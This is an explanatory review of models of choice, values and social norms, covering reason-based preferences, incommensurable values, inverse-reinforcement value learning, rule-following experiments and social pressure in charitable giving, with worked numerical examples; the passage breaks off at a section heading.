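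The other is a coherence condition like Bossert and Suzumura's, but for bundles: the person must choose a bundle if their choices reveal it to be at least as good as every other bundle on the menu. Suppose that, with the counts printed, Carla takes salad over curry and over pie, but takes only the curry when all three are available. This violates the condition, unless P includes some further property that distinguishes the larger menu. Her choices on days without counts don't affect the test, because the full bundles include the context properties and so differ between the two kinds of day.

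The theory's content therefore depends on which properties P contains. If P contains a property of the form "this is option x in context K" for every pair of option and context, any choices satisfy both conditions. Unrestricted norms and unrestricted redescription had the same defect of fitting any choices. Dietrich and List compare choosing P to choosing the candidate variables for a regression, where a statistician can include many variables, within reason.

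Dietrich and List also prove that M never has to vary. We can describe Carla as someone who always cares about all three properties of the dishes and about whether the menu prints calorie counts. Without counts she ranks a filling, cheap dish above a filling, healthy one, and with counts she reverses that ranking. This Carla makes the same choices as the original, so we cannot tell from her choices whether the counts redirect her attention or whether she has a standing preference for eating healthily when they are in view. To choose between such explanations, they would consider what people say about their reasons, physiological evidence and the simplicity of each account.

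### Schwarz's objections

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz sees the model as a new version of multi-attribute utility theory, which represents each option by a list of attributes and ranks the lists. He likes that theory but is less convinced by the model's main addition, a set of attributes that varies with the context. He notes that menu-dependent choices don't require a variable set, and Pauline is an example, since her motivating properties never change. The theorem about M implies more generally that no pattern of choices requires one, so the case for a variable M has to rest on psychology or on better predictions.

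Schwarz also doubts that the model can handle framing effects, such as a shopper who likes yoghurt labelled "80% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "20% fat". The model would have to count the two descriptions as different properties, and Schwarz worries that the same outcome might then have more than one list of properties. Dietrich and List's 2016 definition seems to avoid this problem, because under it the yoghurt has both properties and M determines which one motivates the shopper.

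A more serious objection concerns what it means for a property to motivate someone. Suppose a person prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates this person predicts the same choice. Swapping the cups would reveal the mistake, and Dietrich and List recommend counting a property as motivating only if it makes an observable difference to choice. But if coffee always comes in red cups, the person's choices cannot show whether taste or colour motivates them. Schwarz argues that we also cannot define the motivating properties as the person's reasons and then use them to explain what a reason is.

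In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) define a motivating reason as a proposition that may affect a person's preferences for the options of which it is true. They deliberately don't commit to one account of when a proposition has this effect. That is reasonable for predicting choices, but it leaves the theory incomplete as an account of values, because it takes a person's reasons as given, much as standard theory takes preferences as given.

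Schwarz uses the example of an umbrella to show a different gap in Dietrich and List's model. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but people need not care about rain for its own sake. They care about staying dry, and rain makes carrying an umbrella a way to do that. Schwarz concludes that "reason" can mean either what ultimately matters to a person or any fact suggesting that an option will promote it, and that Dietrich and List model only the first.

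A modeller could still put "it is raining" into the bundles and rank {rain, umbrella} above {rain, no umbrella}. This gives the right choice today, but if the person buys a waterproof coat and leaves the umbrella at home, the supposedly fundamental ranking has to change even though the person values dryness as much as before. Equation (1) avoids this problem by keeping beliefs separate from values, and a modeller who uses bundles should do the same. The 2013 paper helps because it extends the theory to uncertain prospects.

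Schwarz also questions the link between motivation and attention. A person can notice the colour of a cup without being moved by it, so attending to a property isn't enough to make it a reason. An account of values as policies of attention would have to explain how attention is connected to motivation.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Dietrich and List's formula assumes that the person can find a best bundle. They allow gaps in the fundamental ranking, but if the menu has only two options and the person cannot rank the options' bundles, the formula selects neither, even though the person still has to do something.

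Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with a separate stage for this. They divide a decision into three steps:

1. Evaluate: the person assesses the options separately under each relevant value, such as helpfulness or beauty.
2. Commensurate: the person combines these assessments into an overall ranking as far as they can, in a way that may depend on the context. Some pairs of options may remain unranked.
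3. Decide: the person acts on the resulting ranking, complete or not.

Evaluation can take more work than checking whether an option has a property. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action furthers that goal. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not assume that people go through all three steps every time, since people can act out of habit on the results of earlier deliberation.

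The usual alternative in machine learning is a weighted sum of features, U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …, where each f scores the option on one value and each w is that value's weight. This sum gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes have preferential gaps, in which they neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. Values are incommensurable when there is no common scale for trading one against another.

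Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose the person scores each option from 0 to 10 on freedom and on security. The person considers any weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, with the rest on security, and finds no grounds for picking one. They rank one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. This is only one way to put the two values on a common scale.

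| Option | Freedom | Security | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Move | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Move, with a pension | 0 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 5.25 | 4.2 |
| Move to a freer country | 7 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

The pension is better than anything the person had in mind when setting the scale, so it scores 10.5. Moving beats staying when freedom has a weight of 0.4 and loses when it has a weight of 0.6, so the person cannot rank the two. This differs from indifference. If freedom had a single weight of about 0.47, a weighted sum would make staying and moving exactly equal, and adding the pension would make moving better. For this person, the pension improves the option of moving, but they still cannot rank it against staying. They can, however, rank some difficult trade-offs. For example, the freer country beats staying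 at every weight in the range, even though it offers less freedom than staying.

In the decision step, the person might choose any option that they don't rank below another. If they rank neither staying nor moving below the other, they might do either, so an observer who saw them move would be wrong to infer that they preferred moving.

A defender of weighted sums could reply that the person has one true weight and doesn't yet know it. This would explain the same hesitation, which the pension would not resolve. Hesitation alone cannot settle whether there is a correct weight for further reflection to uncover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do cite experiments in which people showed incomplete preferences.

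Commensuration need not use weights. A person might put freedom first and consider security only to break ties, or insist on a minimum of security and then seek as much freedom as possible. Because the steps can vary this much, the three-step model predicts little until someone specifies them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest inferring them from decisions, but concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about what people mean by their values. They propose using language models, which have learned much about how people use words such as "helpful", as one component of a more structured model.

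### Learning what agents value

Researchers have made more progress with weighted sums. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn a grounding, which scores how well each course of action serves each value. They then learn an agent's value system, which is the weight it gives each value.

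In one example, a driver chooses between two routes across a city. The route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the weighted totals are −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. The driver picks the less efficient route despite caring more about efficiency, because the gain in sustainability is large enough to compensate.

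The method learns the grounding from pairs of action sequences, each with a number for how much better one sequence serves a given value than the other. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these numbers. The method learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It adjusts the weights until an agent maximising the weighted sum would take the same actions in the same situations about as often as the observed agent does.

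Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism, which includes avoiding reckless risks, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. In the other, drivers on a network of 714 road segments, adapted from a map of Shanghai, weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The grounding step used 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers.

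| Measure | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs ranked correctly with the learned grounding and the true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Random pairs ranked correctly with the learned grounding and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Learned weights | within about 0.002 of the true weights | sometimes well off |

One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, which reproduced the driver's routes perfectly but wrongly included a concern for sustainability. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights lead to the same routes. This is an example of the wider limits on inferring values from behaviour.

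These accuracy figures come from favourable conditions. The simulations' own scoring rules, not human judges, produced the comparisons. In the second step, the researchers also gave the algorithm the agents' exact decision rules, whereas a real application would have only a sample of behaviour. Every simulated agent maximised a weighted sum, as the method assumes. The results therefore show that the method can recover the preferences of agents who fit its assumptions, but they are not evidence that people fit them. The method would assign a precise set of weights even to someone with a preferential gap.

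In this model, norms affect choices only through their consequences. Breaking a rule may lead to a state in which someone detects and punishes the violation. An agent who follows a rule when nobody is looking would need a separate value for doing so.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. Its algorithm learns one grounding for a whole society, sorts the members into clusters, and learns a set of weights and a way of acting for each cluster. For each pair of action sequences, the data record which one an agent prefers overall and which one the agent thinks better serves each value, with ties allowed. The data no longer have to include the size of these differences.

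They judge a set of clusters by how accurately it predicts the members' preferences and how much the clusters differ from each other. Adding clusters can improve the predictions, but some of the new clusters may be nearly identical.

Asking people about each value separately provides information that their overall choices don't. If two drivers choose different routes but agree on which is more sustainable, they differ in how much they care about sustainability, not in what they think it means. But both methods assume that people largely agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues think this assumption is realistic in some fields, such as medicine, but acknowledge that it can fail elsewhere. Fairness, for example, can mean an equal division of the work or a balance of give and take. If members of a team disagree about that, a single grounding will misrepresent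 some of them, and the method may register their different idea of fairness as a lack of interest in it.

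## Social norms as motives that compete with self-interest

In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' simulations, a norm affects an agent only through what happens after the agent breaks it. But people also follow rules that cost them money and that nobody enforces. Economists often account for this by giving the norm its own term in the utility function:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is what the person earns by taking action a, and V is how much they value those earnings. N(a) is how appropriate other people judge the action to be, and the weight γ is how much the person cares about that. Bossert and Suzumura treated a norm as a list of forbidden options, but in this model the person can break a norm, and does so when they value the money more than acting appropriately.

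Experimenters often study this trade-off with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Suppose the sum is 10 units, and other people rate keeping everything at −1 and an equal split at +1. If each unit adds 1 to V, keeping everything has a utility of 10 − γ and splitting equally has a utility of 5 + γ. The person therefore splits the money equally when γ exceeds 2.5.

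Now add a third option, giving the stranger 2 units, which other people rate at 0.2.

| Option | N | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 3 | Utility if γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 10 | −1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Give 2 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Give 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The person with a weight of 3 gives 2 units because the first 2 units raise the rating by 1.2, and 3 more units would raise it by only 0.8.

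The weight γ is an exchange rate between appropriateness and money, so the model also predicts how choices change with the stakes. If the sum doubles to 20 units, the ratings stay the same, and the only options are keeping everything and splitting equally, the person now splits only when γ exceeds 5. Someone with a weight of 3 would split 10 units equally but keep all 20.

### Paying people to guess what others approve of

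A modeller who could choose N freely could fit any pattern of giving. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, instead measure N by asking people who are not making the choice. These raters read a description of the situation and rate how socially appropriate each action is. A rater earns money by giving the same rating as another rater, so the best strategy is to guess the common view, even when it differs from the rater's own.

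Krupka and Weber used the method on several versions of the dictator game, in which small changes in context can greatly change how much people give. The ratings and the money together accounted for these changes, while most theories of social preferences, which explain giving by a concern for how much others receive, did not. Suppose new instructions lower the rating of keeping everything from −0.5 to −1, while an equal split stays at +1. The weight needed for splitting then falls from 3.33 to 2.5, so everyone whose weight lies between those numbers switches to splitting, even though the amounts of money are the same.

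Krupka and Weber also found that the weight people gave to norms relative to money was fairly constant across experiments. This matters more than a good fit in any one experiment, because a weight that changed each time could not be used to predict behavior in a new one.

The method assumes that raters coordinate on the norm, but they could in principle coordinate on something else, such as what they think the experimenter wants to hear. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. The ratings did not depend on the rater's role, so self-interest does not seem to distort them. A rating also reflects the norm of a particular group. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) studied tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries, and varied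 whom the raters had to match. A modeller likewise has to decide whose approval N represents.

### Following a norm if others do

N represents what others approve of but leaves out what they do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri includes both in her account, in which people follow a social norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) describes conformity with these two expectations as central to her framework.

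In the formula, γ would then depend on the person's descriptive and normative beliefs. Suppose γ is 4 for someone who thinks that most people share and that most people approve of sharing, and 0 for someone who lacks either belief. With 10 units to divide, the first person splits them (9 against 6) and the second keeps everything (10 against 5). For someone who shares out of personal conviction, γ would be 4 whatever they believed about others. In equation (1), that conviction would belong to the values V rather than the norms N.

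The weight needs independent evidence as much as the ratings do. It is circular to infer from someone's generosity that they care about norms and then explain the generosity by that concern. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) avoided this by measuring people's willingness to follow rules in a separate task, where following the rule helped nobody. Participants steered a figure past a series of traffic lights. They earned more by arriving sooner, but the instructions included an unenforced rule to wait for green. According to Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, 62.5 per cent complied. Those who did were later more cooperative in public goods games, in which each group member decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone.

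Concern for other people could not have produced this link by itself, because waiting at the light benefits no one. A general respect for rules would explain both behaviours, but so would another trait that makes people both obedient and cooperative.

### Waiting at a red light

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a simpler version of the task in four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them US workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wanted to separate four motives for following a rule:

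- intrinsic respect for the rule
- extrinsic incentives, such as earnings and sanctions
- social expectations, meaning beliefs about what others do and approve of
- social preferences, meaning concern for the effects on other people

In one experiment, each participant started with 20 money units, worth $1, and lost one every second. The task was to move a circle to a red light and then on to a finishing line. The light turned green after 12 seconds, but participants could go through it at any time. The instructions explained that the fastest participants would earn the most, and then stated that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting typically left a participant with $0.35, and jumping the light left them with $0.85. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty. Incentives therefore favoured breaking the rule, and social preferences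 gave no reason to follow it, so the remaining motives for waiting were respect for the rule and social expectations.

Between 55 and 70 per cent of participants followed the rule, depending on the version. The rate was 70 per cent when they went straight to the task, and 58 per cent when they first answered questions about what each course of action would pay. Some of the waiting in the first group was therefore probably inattention or habit, but most people still waited after working out what it would cost them. The rate was 60 per cent both in a more abstract version with no traffic light and among students in a laboratory.

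Gächter and colleagues' rule required participants to wait, and patient participants complied more often, perhaps because waiting appealed to them for reasons unrelated to the rule. Bicchieri and colleagues removed the waiting. Their 7,033 participants moved a circle up a Y-shaped path, where one branch paid $1.00 and the other $0.50. The rule was to take the $0.50 branch, and between 51 and 62 per cent did.

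Gächter and colleagues report one very different result in the supplement to *Why people follow rules*. When they repeated the task on Mechanical Turk in 2021, only 25 per cent of participants followed the rule. They think something went wrong with the sample, since 60 per cent of participants had internet addresses that suggested a disguised location and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. Even among those new to the task, only 32 per cent complied. Rates of 50 to 65 per cent are more credible, because studies on other platforms and in laboratories have repeatedly found them. But people who have done the task before may well learn that nothing happens when they break the rule.

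### Who follows regardless of others

People had social expectations even about a pointless rule. Gächter and colleagues measured normative beliefs with Krupka and Weber's method, paying raters $2 for matching other raters' answers. Nearly 80 per cent rated following the rule as very socially appropriate, and 90 per cent rated breaking it as somewhat or very inappropriate. Another group guessed what share of participants had followed the rule, and their median guess was 60 per cent, close to the actual share.

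To test whether such beliefs affect behaviour, the researchers asked new participants what they would do in five scenarios. One group's scenarios varied how many people disapproved of breaking the rule, and another's varied how many followed it, in both cases from almost nobody to almost everybody. One of the five matched the real figure from an earlier study, and participants received the payoff from their choice in that scenario, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

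| Response across the five scenarios | Others' disapproval varies | Others' compliance varies |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 19% | 20% |
| Never follows | 29% | 34% |
| Follows once enough others disapprove or comply | 30% | 31% |
| Any other pattern | 22% | 15% |

The share who followed the rule rose from 35 to 56 per cent between the lowest and highest levels of disapproval, and from 29 to 56 per cent between the lowest and highest levels of compliance.

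About three in ten participants thus behaved as Bicchieri's account predicts, at least for one of the two beliefs. The experiment cannot show whether they need both beliefs, because no participant faced scenarios in which both varied. The same limitation applies to the participants who always followed the rule. Gächter and colleagues treat the share of such people as a measure of intrinsic respect for rules, and put it at about 23 per cent after adding data from a later experiment. But someone who would wait however many others jumped the light might do so because they think others would disapprove of jumping it. The share who would follow the rule regardless of what others did or thought could therefore be smaller.

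### Peers, harm and sanctions

In the third set of experiments, participants did the task once alone and then again while watching recordings of up to six other people doing it. Of those who saw no peers in the second round, 77 per cent followed the rule. Watching peers who all complied made no significant difference. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points, and when all six peers jumped the light, compliance fell to 55 per cent. Compliance depended on the proportion of rule-breakers rather than their number. Bicchieri and colleagues expected participants to be more influenced by a violation from a member of their own group than by one from an outsider, but found no such difference.

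Peers may change either the weight a person gives to the norm, as in Bicchieri's account, or the person's ratings of how appropriate each action is. Gächter and colleagues found some evidence of the second. People who had watched others break the rule thought following it was just as appropriate as before, but thought breaking it was less inappropriate. A fixed N, measured before anybody acts, would not reflect this change.

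The last set of experiments added reasons for complying one at a time. In the second condition, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. The third and fourth conditions kept the donation and added a chance that the computer would inspect the decision and take all the earnings of anyone who had broken the rule.

| Condition | Average earnings from breaking the rule | Followed the rule | Would follow whatever others did or thought* |
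|---|---|---|---|
| No consequences | $0.85 | 55% | 27% |
| Donation lost | $0.85 | 61% | 39% |
| Donation lost, 10% chance of inspection | about $0.77 | 62% | 41% |
| Donation lost, 90% chance of inspection | about $0.09 | 78% | 57% |

*Average of the two scenario measures, from separate participants.

Waiting still paid about $0.35, so it was the more profitable choice only when the chance of inspection was 90 per cent. Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations explain most rule-following, and that sanctions and concern for others raise the rate further, but it is high without them. That holds for this task, but the relative importance of these motives depends on the stakes. A violation that injured someone would presumably deter more people than one that cost a charity a dollar. The sanctions also came last, when most participants were already complying,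 leaving fewer people whose behaviour they could change.

### Deference to the experimenter

Participants may have waited because the person paying them had told them to. Gächter and colleagues accept that their result is a kind of experimenter-demand effect, in which people do what they think the researcher wants. They reply that any rule is a demand for certain behaviour, so the effect is what they set out to study. This is a fair reply for rules that an authority issues, such as laws and regulations, but it is weaker for social norms, which often have no author. Deference is also most plausible for the participants who always follow the rule, since someone who simply obeys the experimenter has no reason to care what other participants do. Gächter and colleagues count these same participants as having intrinsic respect for rules.

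Suri and colleagues tested whether it matters who sets the rule. In December 2025 they showed 977 Americans a screen with twenty 10-cent coins that disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20. Half were told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half that another user of the recruitment platform had. Both statements were true, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT and platform users beforehand whether they would impose the rule, and both had sometimes said yes.

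Compliance was 64.3 per cent with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 per cent with the human's, although Suri and colleagues had predicted more compliance with the human's. Participants' beliefs about others did not differ between the two groups either, even though participants felt closer to a fellow user than to ChatGPT (5.7 versus 3.9 on an 11-point scale). The share who would follow the rule at every level of others' disapproval was 35 per cent for ChatGPT and 37 per cent for the human.

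People may comply because they are told that a rule exists, with little regard for who wrote it. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that they accept an AI system's authority as readily as a person's. It also fits better with related work by the same researchers, who found similar compliance with rules from experimenters, strangers, political allies and political opponents. In that work, they estimated that having the experimenter set the rule raised compliance by at most 6.7 percentage points, the upper end of the confidence interval, so the experimenter's authorship explains little of the result. Deference could still play some part, because the experimenter delivered the rule in every case and chose to run a study that contained one.

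The experiment also raises a problem for the utility function, because a weight on N may partly reflect people's own values. People's own opinions of breaking the rule tend to go together with what they believe others think of it. When Suri and colleagues analysed all the beliefs together, participants who themselves thought it acceptable to break the rule complied less, but participants' beliefs about what others thought made no significant difference. Those beliefs did make a significant difference in a separate analysis that left out the other beliefs.

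### Asking what someone like me would do

In every model so far, the person weighs the norm against money. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They argue that people mostly act by answering three questions, taken from James March and Johan Olsen's work on organisations: what sort of situation is this, what sort of person am I, and what do people like me do in situations like this?

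Leibo and colleagues model the mind on a large language model, which continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. A person predicts what someone in their position would do, and then does it. In symbols, the person draws an action a from

p(a | o, z₁, …, z_K)

where o is what they observe and each z is a memory or thought that the situation brings to mind. For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. At no point does Alice assign a value to the apple or to Bob's goodwill.

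The theory allows for incentives to change behaviour. Leibo and colleagues treat listing the options, working out their consequences and picking the best as a routine that people learn and use where others expect it. For example, a manager weighs costs and benefits because colleagues would criticise a decision made without doing so. Their evidence that people can act skilfully without such weighing includes a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. These experts make effective hunting bows but don't know some of the trade-offs in the design, and they often justify their choices by saying that this is how the Hadza do it.

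Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory explains everything that utility theories explain and is simpler, because it needs one mechanism rather than both a maximiser and a utility function. But this count favours their theory, because the one mechanism contains everything a person has absorbed from their culture, which is far more than a rating for each action and a single weight. The theory could also accommodate almost any result after the fact, since a modeller can always suppose that the person saw the situation differently.

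### What would separate the two accounts

Both accounts fit the main results of the red-light experiment. For example, compliance fell from 70 to 58 per cent when participants first answered questions about their earnings. In the utility model, the questions made people notice the cost of waiting. In Leibo and colleagues' account, the questions could have turned a situation about following instructions into one about making money.

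In an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest looking at norms with no material consequences. One of their examples is a bloody conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. They point out that a decision-maker who considered only practical consequences and ignored other people's disapproval would not care. Such cases count against pure self-interest but cannot count against the norm-weighted model, because N can be as large for a gesture as for a gift.

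Varying the price of compliance is a better test. The norm-weighted model implies that each person has one exchange rate between appropriateness and money. An experimenter could estimate a person's γ in a dictator game and use it to predict how much money it would take to get that person to jump a red light. The experimenter would have to collect new appropriateness ratings at each price, because people may think it less inappropriate to break a rule that is expensive to follow. If the ratings stay the same and compliance falls steadily as the price rises, at the rate that γ predicts, people are behaving as though they weigh appropriateness against money. If compliance barely moves until the price changes how people describe the situation, and then drops sharply, Leibo and colleagues' account fits better.

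The existing evidence weakly supports both views. The fairly constant weights in Krupka and Weber's results favour an exchange rate, though Krupka and Weber compared experiments rather than following the same people across tasks. The 10 per cent chance of inspection cut the average gain from breaking the rule from 50 cents to about 42, but compliance hardly changed. The norm-weighted model predicts at least a small rise in compliance, but with about 500 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed it.

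A second test would hold the payoffs and the ratings constant and change only the role. Suppose raters judge jumping the light equally inappropriate for a trainee police officer and a delivery driver, and participants have the same beliefs about what others do. If the same people still wait more often when the instructions cast them as the officer, the formula omits something that affects their choices. A defender could say that the role changes γ, but then γ is no longer a stable fact about the person.

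The appropriateness account must also make predictions that could fail. Leibo and colleagues hold that a language model trained on enough of a culture's text can stand in for the part of people's minds that members of that culture share. Researchers could so use such a model to predict how many people will comply in a set of new tasks, record the predictions in advance, and compare them with those based on measured ratings and weights. The tasks would have to be absent from the model's training data, or its predictions might only reproduce published results.

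## Strategic considerations: audiences, beliefs about others and reasoning as a group

The people who waited at the red light were alone and anonymous, so waiting could not improve anyone's opinion of them. Outside the laboratory, other people often see what we choose. We may choose differently depending on what we expect them to do or think, even if our values stay the same.

### Acting for an audience

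Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, cite studies in which anonymous gifts typically made up less than 1 per cent of donations. They also describe Switzerland's introduction of postal voting, which made voting easier but meant neighbours could no longer see who had done their civic duty. The economist Patricia Funk found that overall turnout did not rise, and that it fell in small communes.

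In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person may do a good deed because they care about the cause, want a reward, or want to look generous. Someone who contributes an amount a, and earns a reward of y for each unit, gets a utility of

(v_a + v_y y)a − C(a) + μ_a E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y E(v_y | a, y)

Here v_a is how much the person cares about the cause, v_y is how much they care about money, and C(a) is the cost of contributing. The E terms are observers' estimates of v_a and v_y, which they cannot see and must infer from the contribution and the reward. The weights μ_a and μ_y represent how much the person wants to look generous and to avoid looking greedy. Both weights are larger when the contribution is more visible.

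Other people rate the action in the norm-weighted utility function, but in this model they judge the person. Their judgement depends on what else could explain the action. Generosity is the obvious explanation when someone gives blood for free, but a donor who is paid may just want the money. A reward adds one reason to contribute but weakens another, because donors get less credit for generosity.

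The second effect can be larger. Suppose contributing costs a²/2, nobody minds looking greedy, and v_a and v_y follow independent normal distributions with the same spread. The average contribution is then

v̄_a + v̄_y y + μ_a / (1 + y²)

where v̄_a and v̄_y are the averages of v_a and v_y. The last term is what people contribute for the sake of their image. It shrinks as the reward rises, because a large contribution becomes weaker evidence of generosity. The table uses v̄_a = 4 and v̄_y = 1, with μ_a = 6 when there is an audience.

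| Reward per unit | Average contribution without an audience | Average contribution with an audience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10.2 |

Without an audience, a higher reward always increases contributions. With an audience, a reward of 2 reduces contributions by more than a quarter, and they return to their no-reward level only when the reward reaches about 6.

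Bénabou and Tirole compare the model with an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme.

| Offer | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| About $7 | 30% | 37% |
| About $7, which the donor could pass on to a charity | 53% | 33% |

The payment discouraged women, and the option of giving it away removed the effect. The changes among men were small. Greater generosity among women would explain the first row but not the second. The model explains both if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, a difference that Bénabou and Tirole assume but do not measure.

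Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the model more directly in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* by varying the audience. They found that paying people to do good is less effective in public than in private, as the model predicts.

People can also be their own audience. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people remember what they did better than why they did it, and so judge their own character by their past actions. They cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which participants could avoid learning how their choices affected others. Many apparent altruists declined to find out and then chose selfishly. Anonymity therefore doesn't remove every concern about image. Some of the people at the red light may have waited in order to think well of themselves.

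Publicity usually encourages good deeds, but like payment, it can raise doubts about donors' motives. If some people care much more about their image than others do, observers start to suspect that donors give for the publicity. The value of a good image also depends on how many others contribute. Where almost everyone gives, refusing suggests unusual selfishness, so people give to avoid the stigma. If few people gave, refusing would carry little stigma, and the same group might settle into not giving.

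### The fund-raiser at the door

DellaVigna and colleagues set out to measure how much people give only because someone is standing in front of them. In 2008, their solicitors approached 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago, collecting for either a well-known local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents had heard of.

Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed, and solicitors skipped households that ticked it. People who enjoy giving should use the warning to be at home, while people who give because they find it hard to refuse should use it to avoid the visit.

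| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with opt-out box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the door, hospital | 41.3% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Answered the door, hurricane centre | 41.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Gave, hospital | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Gave, hurricane centre | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% |

Across both charities, the plain flyer reduced the share of households answering the door by about 9 per cent, and the flyer with the box reduced it by about 23 per cent. The plain flyer did not change the share who gave, perhaps because eager donors stayed in while reluctant ones went out. The box reduced giving by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the hurricane centre. These figures adjust for the solicitor, date, time and neighbourhood.

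Almost all of this fall was in gifts of $10 or less, which roughly halved, while larger gifts hardly changed. We would expect this if the box was mainly used by people who would otherwise have given a little to escape an awkward moment. They do not seem to have given in other ways, since only one household in the whole experiment donated by post or online.

The evidence on answering the door is stronger than the evidence on giving. The fall in giving is significant at the 5 per cent level only when the two charities are combined. In the unadjusted figures, people gave to the hospital more often when they received a flyer with an opt-out box than when they received no flyer, so the result for the hospital depends on adjusting the figures. DellaVigna and colleagues have a good reason to adjust, because they did not run every version in every period and donations fell later in the year.

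To put a dollar value on the discomfort of refusing, the researchers needed to know how readily people change their plans for money. They asked another 11,900 households to complete a survey lasting 5 or 10 minutes, for $0, $5 or $10, and gave some of them a flyer in advance. From the two experiments, they estimated that refusing in person was as unpleasant as losing about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the hurricane centre.

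In the fitted model, someone who would refuse to give to the hospital becomes 15 percentage points less likely to answer the door after noticing the flyer, but only about a third of households notice and remember it, so the average rate of answering falls by much less. The model also implies that about three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any social pressure. But some of them gave more than they wanted to, and only about half of all donors were glad of the visit.

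| Average per household contacted | Hospital, no flyer | Hospital, flyer with opt-out box | Hurricane centre, no flyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the household's welfare | −$1.10 | −$0.56 | −$0.44 |
| Money raised after solicitors' wages | $0.24 | $0.29 | −$0.14 |

The visits therefore left the people solicited worse off on average, although the estimate for the hurricane centre is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The hospital's visits did more harm, even though people liked it better, because they found the hospital harder to refuse. The opt-out box halved the harm and slightly increased the net amount raised, since solicitors no longer spent time on households that had ticked the box.

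People might also have avoided the solicitors because they dislike doorstep conversations, but those who still wanted to give could have done so by post. Or they might have wanted to look generous, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. DellaVigna and colleagues think this explanation fits less well, because 10 to 12 per cent of households ticked the box, which also tells the solicitor that they don't want to give. But ticking a box may be less embarrassing than refusing face to face. If ticking it still causes some shame, as avoidance does for Bernheim and colleagues' donor, the estimates understate the full harm of being asked.

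The results also apply specifically to giving in response to a request at the door. People who resent such requests may give gladly to charities they have chosen themselves.

### Refusing out of greed or fear

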